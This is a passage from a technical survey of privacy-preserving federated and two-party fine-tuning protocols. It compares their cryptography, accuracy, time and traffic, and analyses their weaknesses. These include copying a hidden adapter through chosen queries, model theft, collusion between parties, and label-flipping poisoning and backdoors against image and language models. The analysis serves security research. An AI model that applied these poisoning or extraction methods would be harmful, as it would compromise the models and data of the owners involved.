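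Unlike full fine-tuning and LoRA, linear probing can keep the model secret, because it trains only a classifier on the model's final output. It would also be safer for the model owner than BlindFed, since the client wouldn't need to see any intermediate outputs. BlindFed outperformed linear probing by only 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 with mixed data but by 35.2 points on SVHN, perhaps because SVHN's house numbers look least like the photographs on which the model was originally trained.

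Hiding blocks changed accuracy by at most about 1.5 points in either direction. Adding clients also had little effect on BlindFed's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 94.25% with 10 clients to 93.88% with 50, while LoRA's fell from 96.61% to 94.82%.

### Time and traffic

Running one block on one encrypted image took the server about 136 seconds, so twelve blocks would take 27 minutes. Tastan and Nandakumar do not report the time for a whole round, but at this speed a single pass over a client's 1,000 images would take the server 19 days. A pass over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take one machine 2.6 years. The accuracy tests must therefore have run the altered model on unencrypted images.

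The client does less work. Encrypting and decrypting in batches of eight takes about 0.6 seconds per image for each block, or two hours for 1,000 images, and needs less than 1 GB of memory.

Each encrypted block output takes up 17.33 MB, compared with 6.21 MB unencrypted. Tastan and Nandakumar put the total traffic for a client with $N_k$ images and a model with $L$ blocks at

$$N_k \times L \times 17.33 \text{ MB}$$

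For 1,000 images and 12 blocks, this is 208 GB, and sending the refreshed outputs back nearly doubles it. Ordinary federated learning would send the client a 344 MB model. Hiding blocks does not reduce the traffic, because the server also sends the hidden outputs, masked with noise. If the client makes a new pass in each of the 50 rounds, it downloads more than 10 TB in total.

Tastan and Nandakumar argue that the comparison is fairer for very large models. A model with 22 billion parameters takes up 88 GB, about as much as BlindFed's traffic for 423 images. But that calculation uses the small model's traffic. A larger model would normally have more blocks and longer vectors, so each image would require more traffic.

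Encrypted computation is getting much faster. Tastan and Nandakumar expected graphics processors to speed up the server's work more than tenfold. Jayashankar and colleagues have since run BERT-Base, a text model of similar size, on an encrypted input in 8.8 seconds using eight graphics processors. Their server refreshes its own ciphertexts by bootstrapping and returns only the result. Such a server would not need BlindFed's clients to refresh ciphertexts, but it would still have to send them the block outputs they use to train their adapters.

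FELID avoids this by training the adapters under encryption as well. The server computes encrypted updates to LoRA matrices, and the client sees no block outputs. Zhang and colleagues needed 650.6 seconds to train on a batch of 16 texts, eight times faster than the previous best method. Their model had only two blocks, yet at that rate one pass over 1,000 texts would take 11 hours.

### What BlindFed leaves open

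The encryption protects the images from a curious server, but the server still learns the sum of the clients' adapters. That sum depends on the clients' data, and BlindFed adds no differential privacy to limit what can be inferred from it. With only two clients, each could also recover the other's adapter by subtracting its own from the sum.

Tastan and Nandakumar leave malicious participants to future work. Besides using ordinary images to copy blocks, a malicious client could return any numbers it likes when it refreshes a block's outputs, and so feed inputs of its choice directly into the later blocks. BlindFed does not check that the returned values match the ones the server sent.

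They did not test poisoned adapters either. A single client could control the averaged adapter through model replacement, and secure aggregation would hide that client's adapter from defences such as Krum and FLTrust. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a similar limitation in its own system, where the server receives only ciphertexts.

Poisoning could not damage the foundation model, since training never changes its blocks. The model owner could discard a bad adapter and start again, but the data owners would first have to discover that it contained a backdoor.

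## VeilTune and PrivaDE: two-party protocols for a partly hidden model

BlindFed's clients could copy the hidden blocks because they saw their inputs and outputs. VeilTune is a protocol between a service provider, who owns an adapter, and a data owner, who has labelled text. The data owner sees nothing that depends on the private part of the model.

### A public model with a private adapter

The base model in *VeilTune* is RoBERTa-large, a public language model with 24 blocks. Only the adapter is secret. It consists of rank-4 LoRA matrices in the last eight blocks, about 131,000 parameters in all, and the model owner may already have trained it on other data. The model classifies texts by choosing a word to fill a blank, as in "It was ___" after a film review.

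1. The data owner runs its texts through the first 16 blocks on its own computer. These blocks contain no adapter, so this step needs no cryptography.
2. The data owner splits the resulting activations and the labels into secret shares, and the model owner does the same with the adapter. Each party ends up with one share of everything.
3. For each batch, the two parties run the last eight blocks on the shares and compute the error.
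4. They work backwards through the same blocks and update the adapter, still on shares. The update rule, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these stay in shares too.
5. After the last batch, the data owner sends its share of the adapter to the model owner, who adds the two shares together.

The data owner receives only random-looking numbers. The model owner receives the finished adapter and learns the length of each text and the position of its blank.

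The two parties can multiply a secret by a public weight without exchanging messages. Suppose they hold the secret 5 as the shares 200 and 61, with arithmetic that wraps around at 256. To multiply by 3, each party triples its own share, which gives 88 and 183 after wrapping around. These add up to 271, and 271 − 256 = 15.

Multiplying two secrets requires help from a third party, the dealer, who prepares random numbers before training. The dealer picks $a$ and $b$, computes $c = ab$ and gives each party a share of all three. To multiply the secrets $x$ and $y$, the parties reveal $e = a - x$ and $f = b - y$ to each other and compute shares of

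$$xy = c - eb - fa + ef$$

If $x = 6$, $y = 7$, $a = 10$ and $b = 20$, the parties reveal 4 and 13, and the result is 200 − 80 − 130 + 52 = 42. They learn nothing about $x$ from the 4, because neither knows $a$. But if the dealer told one party that $a$ was 10, that party could work out that $x$ is 6, so the protocol is secure only if the dealer colludes with neither party.

### Copying an adapter by choosing the inputs

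Earlier protocols also hid the text from the model owner, but they let the data owner see some results during training. *VeilTune* shows that a data owner can copy the adapter from these results while following every rule, because the rules let it choose inputs whose results reveal information about the adapter. The designers of the earlier protocols had reasoned that the results were not the adapter itself.

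To steal the adapter, the data owner attaches a new adapter of the same shape to its own copy of the public model. It then trains the new adapter to reproduce the revealed results, much as a curious server in split learning trains a substitute for a client's layers.

*VeilTune* reports this attack on three protocols. SAP reveals the activations that leave the adapted blocks. PrivTuner, which uses homomorphic encryption, and *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which uses secure multi-party computation, reveal only the model's raw scores for each class. SecP-Tuning trains without backpropagation by trying many candidate settings and keeping the ones that score well. It normally trains a prompt, so the test used a version that trains an adapter instead.

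A passive attacker used only its training batches, while an active one added 512 public sentences to each batch as extra queries. The table shows how often the copy gave the same answer as the finished adapter, using results from a single training step. The task in SST-2 is to decide whether a film review is positive, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another.

| Data owner's model | Agreement, SST-2 | Agreement, RTE | Accuracy on RTE, copy and original |
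|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own data, no attack | 88.1% to 90.6% | 72.0% to 72.4% | 65.1%, not applicable |
| SAP, passive | 99.2% | 93.0% | 74.8%, 76.8% |
| PrivTuner, passive | 93.2% | 66.7% | 62.0%, 76.8% |
| PrivTuner, active | 97.8% | 87.8% | 75.0%, 76.8% |
| SecP-Tuning, passive | 91.0% | 69.1% | 62.5%, 72.7% |
| SecP-Tuning, active | 94.3% | 82.9% | 72.7%, 72.7% |

The SST-2 figures overstate the attack's strength, because the task is so easy that any decent model agrees with the adapter about 90% of the time. RTE is a better test. The model owner had trained its adapter on 1,905 examples and the data owner had only 32, but copying the adapter gave the data owner most of the benefit of the extra examples.

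The choice of inputs matters most when the protocol reveals little. With 32 examples and two classes, the class scores are only 64 numbers, far too few to determine 131,000 parameters. On RTE, the passive copies were worse than the model the data owner could train alone. The 512 extra sentences raise the total to 1,088 numbers. SAP's activations contain 1,024 numbers per token, so its attacker needs no extra sentences.

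VeilTune protects the adapter by revealing no answers. Its security proof shows that a program given no information about the adapter could generate messages with exactly the same distribution as those the data owner receives, so the messages cannot contain information about the adapter. The proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol. VeilTune would not detect a malicious party altering its shares.

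The proof also does not cover what the finished adapter reveals. The model owner could study it for traces of the training texts, and VeilTune adds no differential privacy to limit what the owner might find. If the model owner then sells access to the adapted model, a data owner who becomes a customer can get the answers that VeilTune withheld during training. Customers could also use the model's answers to train a copy of it. *StolenLoRA* (2025) demonstrates this kind of theft on image models, generating synthetic pictures and using a limited number of queries on those about which the copy is least certain.

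### Keeping the arithmetic accurate

Exponentials are a problem for training on shares, as they are for BlindFed. VeilTune uses the same polynomial as BlindFed, which is accurate only near zero, so it divides the input by 128, applies the polynomial, and squares the result seven times to undo the division. For an input of −4, this gives the correct 0.018, whereas BlindFed's version gave 2.16. Under homomorphic encryption, seven more multiplications in a row would use up much of the number a ciphertext can support, but with secret shares they only require more messages.

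Rounding causes a harder problem. VeilTune stores each number as a whole number, with 16 binary digits for the fractional part, so every product has 32 fractional digits and needs trimming. Each party can trim its own share without sending any messages, but occasionally the trimmed shares combine to give a result that is wrong by about four billion. For a product of size $|x|$, the probability of this error is about $|x| \cdot 2^{-31}$. That is roughly one in 21 million for a product of 100, but a training step trims millions of numbers. Adam's running averages would then carry the error into every later step.

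The solution is to discard the damaged steps. A corrupted gradient usually has entries of around 10 million, and healthy entries are rarely above 1, so the parties check on shares whether any entry exceeds 10. The answer is a secret bit $o$, which is 1 if the step is healthy. They then update each stored value $\omega$ as

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + o\,(\omega' - \omega)$$

where $\omega'$ is the proposed new value. If $o$ is 0, nothing changes, and neither party finds out.

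VeilTune discarded about 10% of steps on SST-2 and half on Yelp reviews, which are longer. Its accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points from that of plaintext training with the same steps left out. On RTE, accuracy was 65.7% when VeilTune skipped the damaged steps and 52.7%, close to guessing, in a run that kept them.

### Accuracy, time and traffic

The tests used 16 training examples per class. "Plaintext" in the table means the same training without cryptography. The fast network carried 3 gigabits per second and the slow one 200 megabits per second.

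| Task | Accuracy: plaintext, VeilTune, SecP-Tuning | Hours: fast network, slow network | Traffic per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86.7%, 86.4%, 88.1% | 2.5, 27.7 | 3.9 TB |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 92.0%, 90.3%, 85.2% | 11.8, 126.2 | 20.5 TB |
| AG News (news topics) | 87.6%, 87.0%, 81.3% | 6.1, 68.1 | 10.7 TB |
| RTE (inference) | 66.5%, 65.0%, 53.0% | 6.5, 68.4 | 11.4 TB |

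The cryptography reduces accuracy only slightly, but it generates a lot of traffic. Training on 32 short sentences took 3.9 TB, and preparing the dealer's random numbers adds about a quarter more. The traffic depends on the number of training steps and only indirectly on the size of the dataset. One pass over 10,000 sentences of the same length would take 313 steps, which means about 8 TB of traffic and about five hours on the fast network.

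Much of the saving over a simpler design comes from skipping work that cannot affect the result. VeilTune joins the real tokens in a batch into one sequence, whereas ordinary software pads short texts to the length of the longest. This reduces the traffic for a step on SST-2 from 42.0 to 22.6 GB, not counting the adapter update. *VeilTune* reports 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB for SecP-Tuning on the same task, but takes these figures from SecP-Tuning's own tests on different hardware.

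The model owner never sees the training data, so it cannot check its quality. A data owner could submit false labels or plant a backdoor. The model owner could only test the finished adapter, and those tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

### PrivaDE: judging the data first

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) scores a dataset before the model owner decides whether to buy it, and does no training. The protocol is meant for online data markets, where neither side has reason to trust the other, so it has to withstand malicious parties.

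PrivaDE divides the model owner's network into three blocks, A, B and C. Secure computation that protects against malicious parties has very high overhead, so PrivaDE uses it only for the small first block.

1. Both parties publish commitments to their secrets, the data owner for every record and label and the model owner for its weights. A commitment is a short code that fixes a value without revealing it, so nobody can swap the value later.
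2. The data owner picks a small sample of its records, 50 out of 1,000 in the tests, and proves that it is representative.
3. The two parties run block A on the sample under a maliciously secure two-party protocol. Only the data owner receives the output.
4. The data owner, who has received block B's weights in readable form, runs block B and sends the output to the model owner.
5. The model owner runs block C, which gives the predictions, and commits to them.
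6. A second secure computation compares the predictions with the labels and gives both parties the score.

In steps 4 and 5, the parties attach zero-knowledge proofs that they ran their blocks correctly. Proving everything would be slow, so in the experiments each party committed to all its intermediate results and the other chose some at random to check. With 100 records and a ten-layer network, checking six layers for each of 25 records covers 15% of the work and has a just over 80% chance of catching a party who falsifies a tenth of the records.

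### What PrivaDE reveals, and what it costs

The data owner learns block B's weights and sees the outputs of blocks A and B. The model owner sees the output of block B. Wong and colleagues accept this leakage in exchange for speed and propose three measurements to help the parties decide whether it is tolerable.

- For the model owner's first risk, they train a substitute for block A on as many examples as the data owner would see, and measure how much accuracy the whole network loses with the substitute in place. A large loss means that block A is hard to copy.
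- They estimate how useful blocks A and B together would be for other tasks, using a score called LogME.
- For the data owner's risk, they train a network to turn block B's output back into pictures. They accept a split if the average similarity to the originals is below 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical, because people can't usually recognise such pictures.

These tests are only as reliable as the attacks they use, and Wong and colleagues report no test results for the networks in their experiments. The first test matters most, because block A can be tiny. In the handwriting experiment it had 78 parameters, in three filters of 26 numbers each, and the data owner saw their output at 576 positions in every picture. Fifty pictures are probably more than enough to work out 78 numbers. Wong and colleagues cite research in which copying took around 10,000 queries, but that was for entire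 networks.

They also scramble block A's output with a secret mixer, which block B undoes. This stops the data owner from attaching another public first layer to block B. It does not stop the data owner from copying block A and the mixer together, since the data owner observes the two combined.

In the next table, "revealed" is block B's share of the parameters in the published layer lists. The model owner first distilled its network into a smaller one, and the accuracy is for that smaller network. Traffic is the data sent during the two secure computations.

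| Pictures | Revealed | Accuracy | Time after preparation | Total time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 11% | 91% | 45 seconds | 13 minutes | 436 GB |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 82% | 27% | 66 seconds | 13 minutes | 381 GB |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Under 0.01% | 5% | 15 minutes | 56 minutes | 1,586 GB |

Both parties ran on one computer, so these times leave out network delays. Sending 436 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly an hour, although most of that traffic comes from preparation that the parties can do in advance. The small networks' scores broadly matched those from the originals, with correlations of 0.87, 0.85 and 0.63.

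PrivaDE also relies on outside parties during setup. A "data authority" checks that the records are genuine, and a "model authority" checks the split. In the proposed marketplace, the data owner sends its records to the data authority and the model owner submits its model to the model authority, so at least one other party can read each owner's secret.

### Worthless data and poisoned data

The score combines three quantities:

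$$\phi = 0.2\,l + 0.1\,u + 0.7\,d$$

Here $l$ is the model's average error on the sample, $u$ is how uncertain its predictions are, and $d$ is how varied the records are. These weights come from Wong and colleagues' tests, and a model owner can choose others.

PrivaDE's scoring works reasonably well against worthless data. In the tests, some sellers offered pictures of only one class, and others offered many copies of one picture. The model owner repeatedly bought the dataset with the highest score and retrained the model. The model's accuracy rose faster than when the owner bought at random or chose datasets by uncertainty alone. On CIFAR-10, however, PrivaDE did no better than an existing method based only on variety.

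However, false labels raise the score of poisoned data. Suppose the model gives a picture of a 7 a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 1% chance of being a 1. The error is 0.11 with the correct label and 4.61 with the label "1". The formula counts a large error as a sign that the model has something to learn, whether the example is difficult or mislabeled. Wong and colleagues did not test deliberately false labels.

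The data owner could also cheat through the sample. To check the sample, the model owner picks records at random (20 in the tests), and the data owner proves that each is close to a sampled record. Even if all 20 proofs must succeed, a dataset in which a tenth of the records resemble nothing in the sample would pass 12% of the time. The check also ignores labels, so the data owner could label the 50 sampled records correctly and the other 950 falsely. In the published protocol, the final computation checks the labels and predictions against their commitments, but not the records used to calculate the variety term, which has the largest weight. The data authority is therefore the main defence against poisoned data.

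Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, use a score that should penalise false labels. They estimate how the seller's data would change the model's parameters, $\Delta\theta_D$, and how the buyer's own test data would change them, $\Delta\theta_T$. The score depends on how far the two changes point the same way:

$$\frac{\langle \Delta\theta_D, \Delta\theta_T \rangle}{\lVert \Delta\theta_T \rVert^2}$$

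If the buyer's data moves two parameters by (1, 0), a seller whose data moves them by (0.8, 0.6) gets a score of 0.8, and one whose false labels move them by (−0.8, 0.6) gets −0.8. A backdoor could still go undetected, because the buyer's test data doesn't contain the trigger. SecDVA hides the whole model and withstands malicious buyers and sellers, but it needs a dealer who colludes with neither. Scoring one batch on a large model took about two hours.

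### What stops a seller from switching the data

A good score does not guarantee that the seller will deliver the records that were scored. In PrivaDE the buyer eventually receives the records and does the training itself, so it can compare them with the commitments. The seller uploads the encrypted dataset and must prove that the key opens the file before revealing it. A program on a blockchain releases the payment when the seller reveals the key. In the published outline, that proof does not establish that the contents match the commitments, so a buyer might discover a switch only after paying. Wong and colleagues present this part as a proof of concept.

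The problem is harder if the data owner never hands over its records, as in VeilTune. The owner could earn a good score with one dataset and train on another, and VeilTune has no check for this. The training protocol would have to verify that the shares it receives add up to the committed data. Wang and colleagues built such a check for their scoring protocol, but no one has added it to VeilTune. Their check took 2 milliseconds for a 32 MB dataset, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier method based on a standard hash function. It would confirm only that the data is the same, so it would not detect data that was already poisoned when the owner committed to it.

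### From one data owner to many

VeilTune and PrivaDE are two-party protocols between a model owner and a data owner, and neither paper describes a version for a federation. The obvious way to extend VeilTune is to give every party a share of everything, but the overhead would rise steeply with each new party.

*Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having the model owner train with one data owner at a time. After each step the model owner receives the new weights in readable form, so it can take the next step with a different data owner with no extra overhead. The protocol remains secure even if some parties collude. A classifier on top of a public image network took under eight hours to train this way and reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training.

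Copying this approach would weaken VeilTune. The model owner would see the adapter before and after each data owner's turn, and could try gradient inversion on the difference. *Pencil* lets data owners add noise to limit this attack. Data owners in *Pencil* also see the model's predictions on their own data, and the same kind of result exposed the adapter in PrivTuner.

As a compromise, each data owner could pass its share of the unfinished adapter to the next, so that the model owner sees only the final result. But a data owner who colluded with the model owner could still reconstruct the adapter at the handover, and nobody has worked out such a protocol or proved it secure. The data owners could also send shares of their data to a few servers that are assumed not to collude, which avoids the overhead of many parties but requires trust in those servers.

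PrivaDE can score many datasets by running once for each, but the scores don't account for overlap between datasets. Two sellers with the same records would both score well, even though the second would add nothing once the model owner had bought from the first. The model owner therefore has to retrain and rescore the remaining datasets after each purchase. Buying from ten sellers this way would take 55 runs, or about 12 hours at the speed of the MNIST test. Each seller would also receive block B before the model owner decided whether to buy from them.

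## WW-FL, FuSeFL and PriFFT: training on secret shares

One way to extend VeilTune to many data owners was to have them send shares of their data to a few servers. *WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole federation this way. The servers train the model on shares, so clients never receive any part of it, and no single server can read the data or the parameters.

In one example, three companies want a model for medical diagnosis that they can use without anyone, themselves included, having a copy of it. Patients could divide their data among, say, the police, a court and a private firm in their own country, which are under the same laws and unlikely to conspire.

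### One weight's path through WW-FL

WW-FL has three layers. Clients send shares of their records to a local cluster of servers and can then go offline. Each cluster trains the model on its own clients' records, and a set of global servers averages the results.

Suppose one weight in the model is 50, the arithmetic wraps around at 256, and there are two clusters of two servers each.

1. The global servers hold the weight as 180 and 126, because 306 − 256 = 50.
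2. To pass it to cluster 1, the first global server splits 180 into 100 and 80, and the second splits 126 into 200 and 182. Cluster server A receives 100 and 200, which make 44 after wrapping around. Server B receives 80 and 182, which make 6. Together they hold 50 again.
3. A and B train on shares of their clients' records. Say this raises the weight to 54, which they now hold as 30 and 24.
4. A splits 30 into 210 and 76, B splits 24 into 90 and 190, and they send the pieces back. The global servers now hold 44 and 10.
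5. Cluster 2 started from the same weight and reached 58, which arrives as 20 and 38. The global servers add these to what they have, which gives 64 and 48, and halve the results. They end up with 32 and 24, so the new weight is 56, the average of 54 and 58.

Halving each share works here because neither sum wraps around. Real systems use a much larger limit and have to correct for sums that do wrap around.

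Clusters can have different numbers of servers and use different protocols. In one four-server protocol, three servers hold each share, so the receivers can accept the majority value and a single malicious server can't change the result.

After training, a client can send its cluster a query in shares. The servers compute the prediction and reveal only that. Marx and colleagues treat copying the model from its predictions as a separate problem and suggest limiting the number of queries.

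### What training on shares costs

Step 3 takes almost all the time, because the servers have to multiply secret weights by secret data.

Marx and colleagues timed a cluster training LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, for five passes over 200 pictures from each of ten clients. This took 315 seconds and required 5.28 GB of traffic between the servers, while ordinary training took 0.07 seconds. Averaging the models from ten clusters took 0.023 seconds and required no traffic, because the global servers only have to add up their own shares.

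At that speed, 500 rounds take 44 hours and generate 26 TB of traffic. A single cluster serving all the clients would need 438 hours and generate about the same traffic. The three-layer design is faster because ten clusters work at once.

Clients do very little work. Over 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, each client uploads about 10 MB in total, less than the size of one copy of the network.

Pooling ten clients' data also helped the model learn, with WW-FL reaching 85.68% accuracy after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.95% for ordinary federated learning. These tests ran on unprotected data. On the digits, simulating the rounding errors that secure computation adds changed accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Marx and colleagues did not time secure training for the larger CIFAR-10 network.

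### Why clients can submit only bad data

In ordinary federated learning, a malicious client returns model parameters, so it can multiply its changes by ten and dominate the average. A WW-FL client only supplies records and labels, and the servers do the training. Marx and colleagues argue that this confines malicious clients to data poisoning, which is usually weaker than manipulating parameters, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found.

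The argument depends on the shares containing valid examples, but the servers can't read the examples to confirm this. WW-FL guarantees that a client's shares are consistent with each other but describes no check that the shared values make sense.

A label is normally a list of numbers, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and training subtracts it from the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives the right class a 10% chance, the result is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A client who shares 100 instead of 1 changes this to −99.9, so the example has about a hundred times the effect on the update. That would give the attacker back much of the power of a scaled update. The servers could use the shares to check that every entry in a label is 0 or 1, but this would add overhead.

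### The label-flipping tests

Marx and colleagues tested four attacks, all of which keep the pictures and change the labels.

| Attack | New label |
|---|---|
| Random | Any class, chosen at random |
| Targeted | Class 0 becomes class 1 |
| Static | The order of the classes is reversed, so 3 becomes 6 |
| Dynamic | The class that the attackers' own model considers least likely |

There were 1,000 clients in ten clusters, with 100 taking part in each round, and 1%, 10% or 20% of them were malicious. The attackers were either spread evenly across the clusters or concentrated in as few as possible, with an honest majority in each.

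The dynamic attack was the strongest. With 20% malicious clients and plain averaging, it reduced the accuracy of ordinary federated learning on CIFAR-10 to below 30%. It also lowered WW-FL's accuracy, especially when the attackers were grouped together, but never below that of the ordinary system. Robust averaging rules protected the ordinary system but made only a small difference to WW-FL. Marx and colleagues conclude that such defences are optional in WW-FL.

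I think the tests show less than that. WW-FL was already almost 20 points ahead after 500 rounds without an attack, so staying ahead under attack is weak evidence that it resists attacks. Both systems also faced the same false labels. The comparison therefore shows that pooling data dilutes bad labels, but it doesn't measure what WW-FL gains by ruling out altered updates, the main argument for the design.

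The attacks were also meant only to lower accuracy. A client can still plant a backdoor through poisoned data alone, as Perifanis and Pavlidis's attackers did, and hiding the parameters does nothing to stop it. WW-FL's servers would be less able to notice the poisoning because they can't look at the pictures.

An operator who still wants a defence will need more resources. The next table shows the resources needed to combine ten clusters' models once over a simulated intercontinental network.

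| Averaging rule | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.023 seconds | None |
| Trimmed mean | 327 seconds | 1.0 GB |
| Trimmed mean, new variant | 558 seconds | 12 MB |
| FLTrust | 1,713 seconds | 5.3 GB |

The ordinary trimmed mean discards the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter. Marx and colleagues' variant checks a random sample of parameters (100 in the table), finds the four clusters that are most often at the extremes, and excludes them entirely. It did better than the ordinary trimmed mean when the attackers were packed into as few clusters as possible. This makes sense because the 200 attackers must stay a minority in each cluster of 100, so nearly all of them fit in four clusters, the same number the variant excludes. But the variant also discards four of the ten clusters when everyone is honest, and it takes longer than training.

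### What the argument needs from the servers

Unlike a client, a server can change a weight by altering its own share. If server A in the example changes its share from 30 to 33, the cluster's weight becomes 57 instead of 54, and B sees nothing unusual. In a real system with a larger limit, A could just as easily add 3,000. Hiding the parameters therefore prevents altered updates only if the servers follow the protocol or use a version of it that detects cheating.

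Marx and colleagues describe twelve combinations of curious and malicious parties that the design could handle with suitable protocols. Their prototype covers the easiest, with two curious servers and a trusted helper. The helper does the same job as VeilTune's dealer and must not collude with either server.

The model's secrecy also depends on every cluster, because each one receives a full set of shares of the global model in every round. With ten two-server clusters and a pair of global servers, collusion within any of the eleven pairs reveals the whole model. Collusion in a cluster also exposes its clients' records. Adding clusters makes training faster but creates more places where the model could leak.

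Clients who can't find servers they trust could jointly hold the key to a homomorphically encrypted model. Marx and colleagues compare WW-FL with Hercules, which works this way. Hercules's largest test had 50 clients and reached 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 41 hours. The two systems used networks and hardware too different to compare their speeds fairly.

### FuSeFL: clients train in pairs

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini object that WW-FL makes clients upload their entire datasets, in shares, to outside servers. Federated learning was supposed to keep data with the clients, and a hospital's contracts or regulators may not allow it to upload patient data even as shares. They add that hospitals and banks already have powerful computers, so they have little reason to rent others.

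FuSeFL has the clients do the secure training themselves, two at a time. Two aggregation servers each hold one share of the model.

1. For each pair of clients, the first server sends its share of the model to one client and the second server sends its share to the other.
2. Each client keeps one share of its own data and sends the other share to its partner.
3. The two clients train the model together on shares.
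4. They return their shares of the trained model to the two servers, which average the shares from all the pairs.

FuSeFL trusts one of the two servers. This server pairs the clients and relays all messages between partners, so that neither knows who the other is. It changes the pairs every round and avoids matching clients that seem likely to collude, such as two with the same owner.

Each client still sends out data, in the form of one of its two shares, to another client that might be a competitor. The advantage over WW-FL is that the other share always stays with the client that owns the data.

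### Who could put FuSeFL's model back together

Between them, two partners hold both shares of the model, so they could read it by adding the shares together. FuSeFL relies on anonymity to prevent this. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini say that collusion between clients in different pairs is harmless, because their shares don't reveal anything sensitive.

That seems wrong for the protocol as published, because the servers appear to send every pair the same two shares. If a client in one pair holds 180 and a client in another pair holds 126, they can add their shares modulo 256 to get the weight, 50. The servers could prevent this by drawing fresh shares for each pair.

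If clients were paired at random, a company that secretly controlled 10 of 100 clients would have a 39% chance in each round that at least two of them were partners, even with fresh shares. The trusted server can lower that chance only if it knows the clients are connected. The other server, which FuSeFL treats as curious, already holds one share and could get the second with the help of a single client. FuSeFL therefore has to assume that neither server colludes with any client.

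WW-FL's argument about poisoning does not apply to FuSeFL either. A FuSeFL client holds a share of every parameter, so it can shift any weight by adding to its share, just as a dishonest server can in WW-FL. The client cannot see the weights it is changing, so ruining the model would be easier than planting a backdoor. FuSeFL assumes that clients follow the protocol and leaves poisoning out of its threat model.

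### How much faster pairs are

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini built their own version of WW-FL with the same secure-computation protocol as FuSeFL, which makes the comparison fairer. With 16,000 clients and 16 WW-FL clusters, FuSeFL was up to 9.6 times as fast, although its communication took about 32 times as long.

Most of this advantage comes from having more computers. FuSeFL has 8,000 pairs training at once and WW-FL has 16 clusters, so a WW-FL operator could narrow the gap by adding clusters. The comparison also assumes that clients' machines can handle secure training, which may be true of a hospital's computers but is not true of phones. The experiments ran on one four-core machine, so the timings for 16,000 clients must be at least partly projections.

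FuSeFL lost little accuracy in a test on handwritten digits with 16 clients. LeNet reached 99.2% accuracy when partners trained on one client's data and then the other's, the same as secure training on all the data together. The faster method, training two copies at once and averaging them, reached 99.0%.

### PriFFT: shared computation for language models

*PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of joint computation to fine-tuning language models. The two parties are a client and the model owner's server. Unlike in WW-FL and FuSeFL, the model owner has a readable copy of the model in every round. PriFFT hides the trained part from clients and each client's data from the owner.

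At the start of a round, the server splits the trainable parameters into two shares, and the client does the same with a batch of examples and labels. Each sends one share to the other. They compute the gradient together, and each ends up with a share of it. The client then masks its share using secure aggregation, so the server can recover only the average gradient across all clients.

| Value | Who can read it |
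|---|---|
| Frozen layers | The server and every client |
| Trainable parameters | The server |
| Examples and labels | The client that owns them |
| One client's gradient | Nobody, if there are several clients |
| Average gradient | The server |

PriFFT trains only the classifier and the pooler, a small layer just before it. In BERT-base, these two layers have about 592,000 of the model's 110 million parameters, or 0.5%. The other layers are frozen and exposed to clients. The tests used public models, so this revealed nothing secret, but a company with a secret model would be giving clients 99.5% of it.

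PriFFT saves traffic with function secret sharing. To square a secret $x$, the parties reveal $\hat{x} = x + r$, where $r$ is a random number that neither knows, and use

$$x^2 = \hat{x}^2 - 2r\hat{x} + r^2$$

To square a secret-shared number $x$, the parties reveal $x + r$, where $r$ is a random mask. A trusted dealer has already given them shares of $r$ and $r^2$, so they can compute shares of $x^2$ as $(x + r)^2 - 2(x + r)r + r^2$. If $x = 6$ and $r = 10$, they reveal 16, and the result is 256 − 320 + 100 = 36. This halves the traffic, because an ordinary multiplication requires them to reveal two masked numbers instead of one.

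Squaring is useful because PriFFT computes exponentials as

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{2^m}\right)^{2^m}$$

which takes $m$ squarings in a row. With $m = 8$ and $x = 1$, this gives 2.713, and the true value is 2.718.

### PriFFT's accuracy and overhead

PriFFT (You et al.) tests two versions of its protocol. In the careful version, the parties exchange messages whenever they round a product. In the fast version, each party rounds its own share in most steps, which reduces traffic but causes more errors. The table shows accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and at judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

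| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | PriFFT, careful | PriFFT, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 85.13% | 84.21% | 83.72% |
| BERT-base, RTE | 61.01% | 58.85% | 57.43% |
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 | 85.55% | 84.01% | 82.96% |
| RoBERTa-large, RTE | 57.76% | 56.32% | 54.79% |

Across nine models and three tasks, the careful version lost between 0.8 and 2.5 points and the fast version between 1.4 and 3.6.

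Training so little of the model probably reduces accuracy more than the cryptography does. VeilTune scored 65.0% on RTE with RoBERTa-large after training on 32 examples, while PriFFT scored 56.3% with about 2,500 examples available. VeilTune trained adapters in eight blocks, but its fill-in-the-blank format may also have helped.

The overhead below is for one pass over the 67,300 SST-2 examples with BERT-base. ABY2 is an older secret-sharing protocol that You and colleagues ran on the same graphics processor and network.

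| Method | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PriFFT, careful | 45 minutes | 384 GB |
| PriFFT, fast | 19 minutes | 70 GB |
| ABY2 | 110 minutes | 1.59 TB |

PriFFT reports no time for ordinary fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much the protection slows training. These times also can't be compared with WW-FL's 315 seconds per round, because WW-FL trains a whole image model from scratch over a slower network.

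The overhead measurements also involved only one client. The average gradient is then that client's own gradient, which the server could try to invert. Each additional client needs its own joint computation with the server, a bottleneck that FuSeFL's client pairs were meant to remove.

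## CliCooper and RISE: proving who trained and owns a divided model

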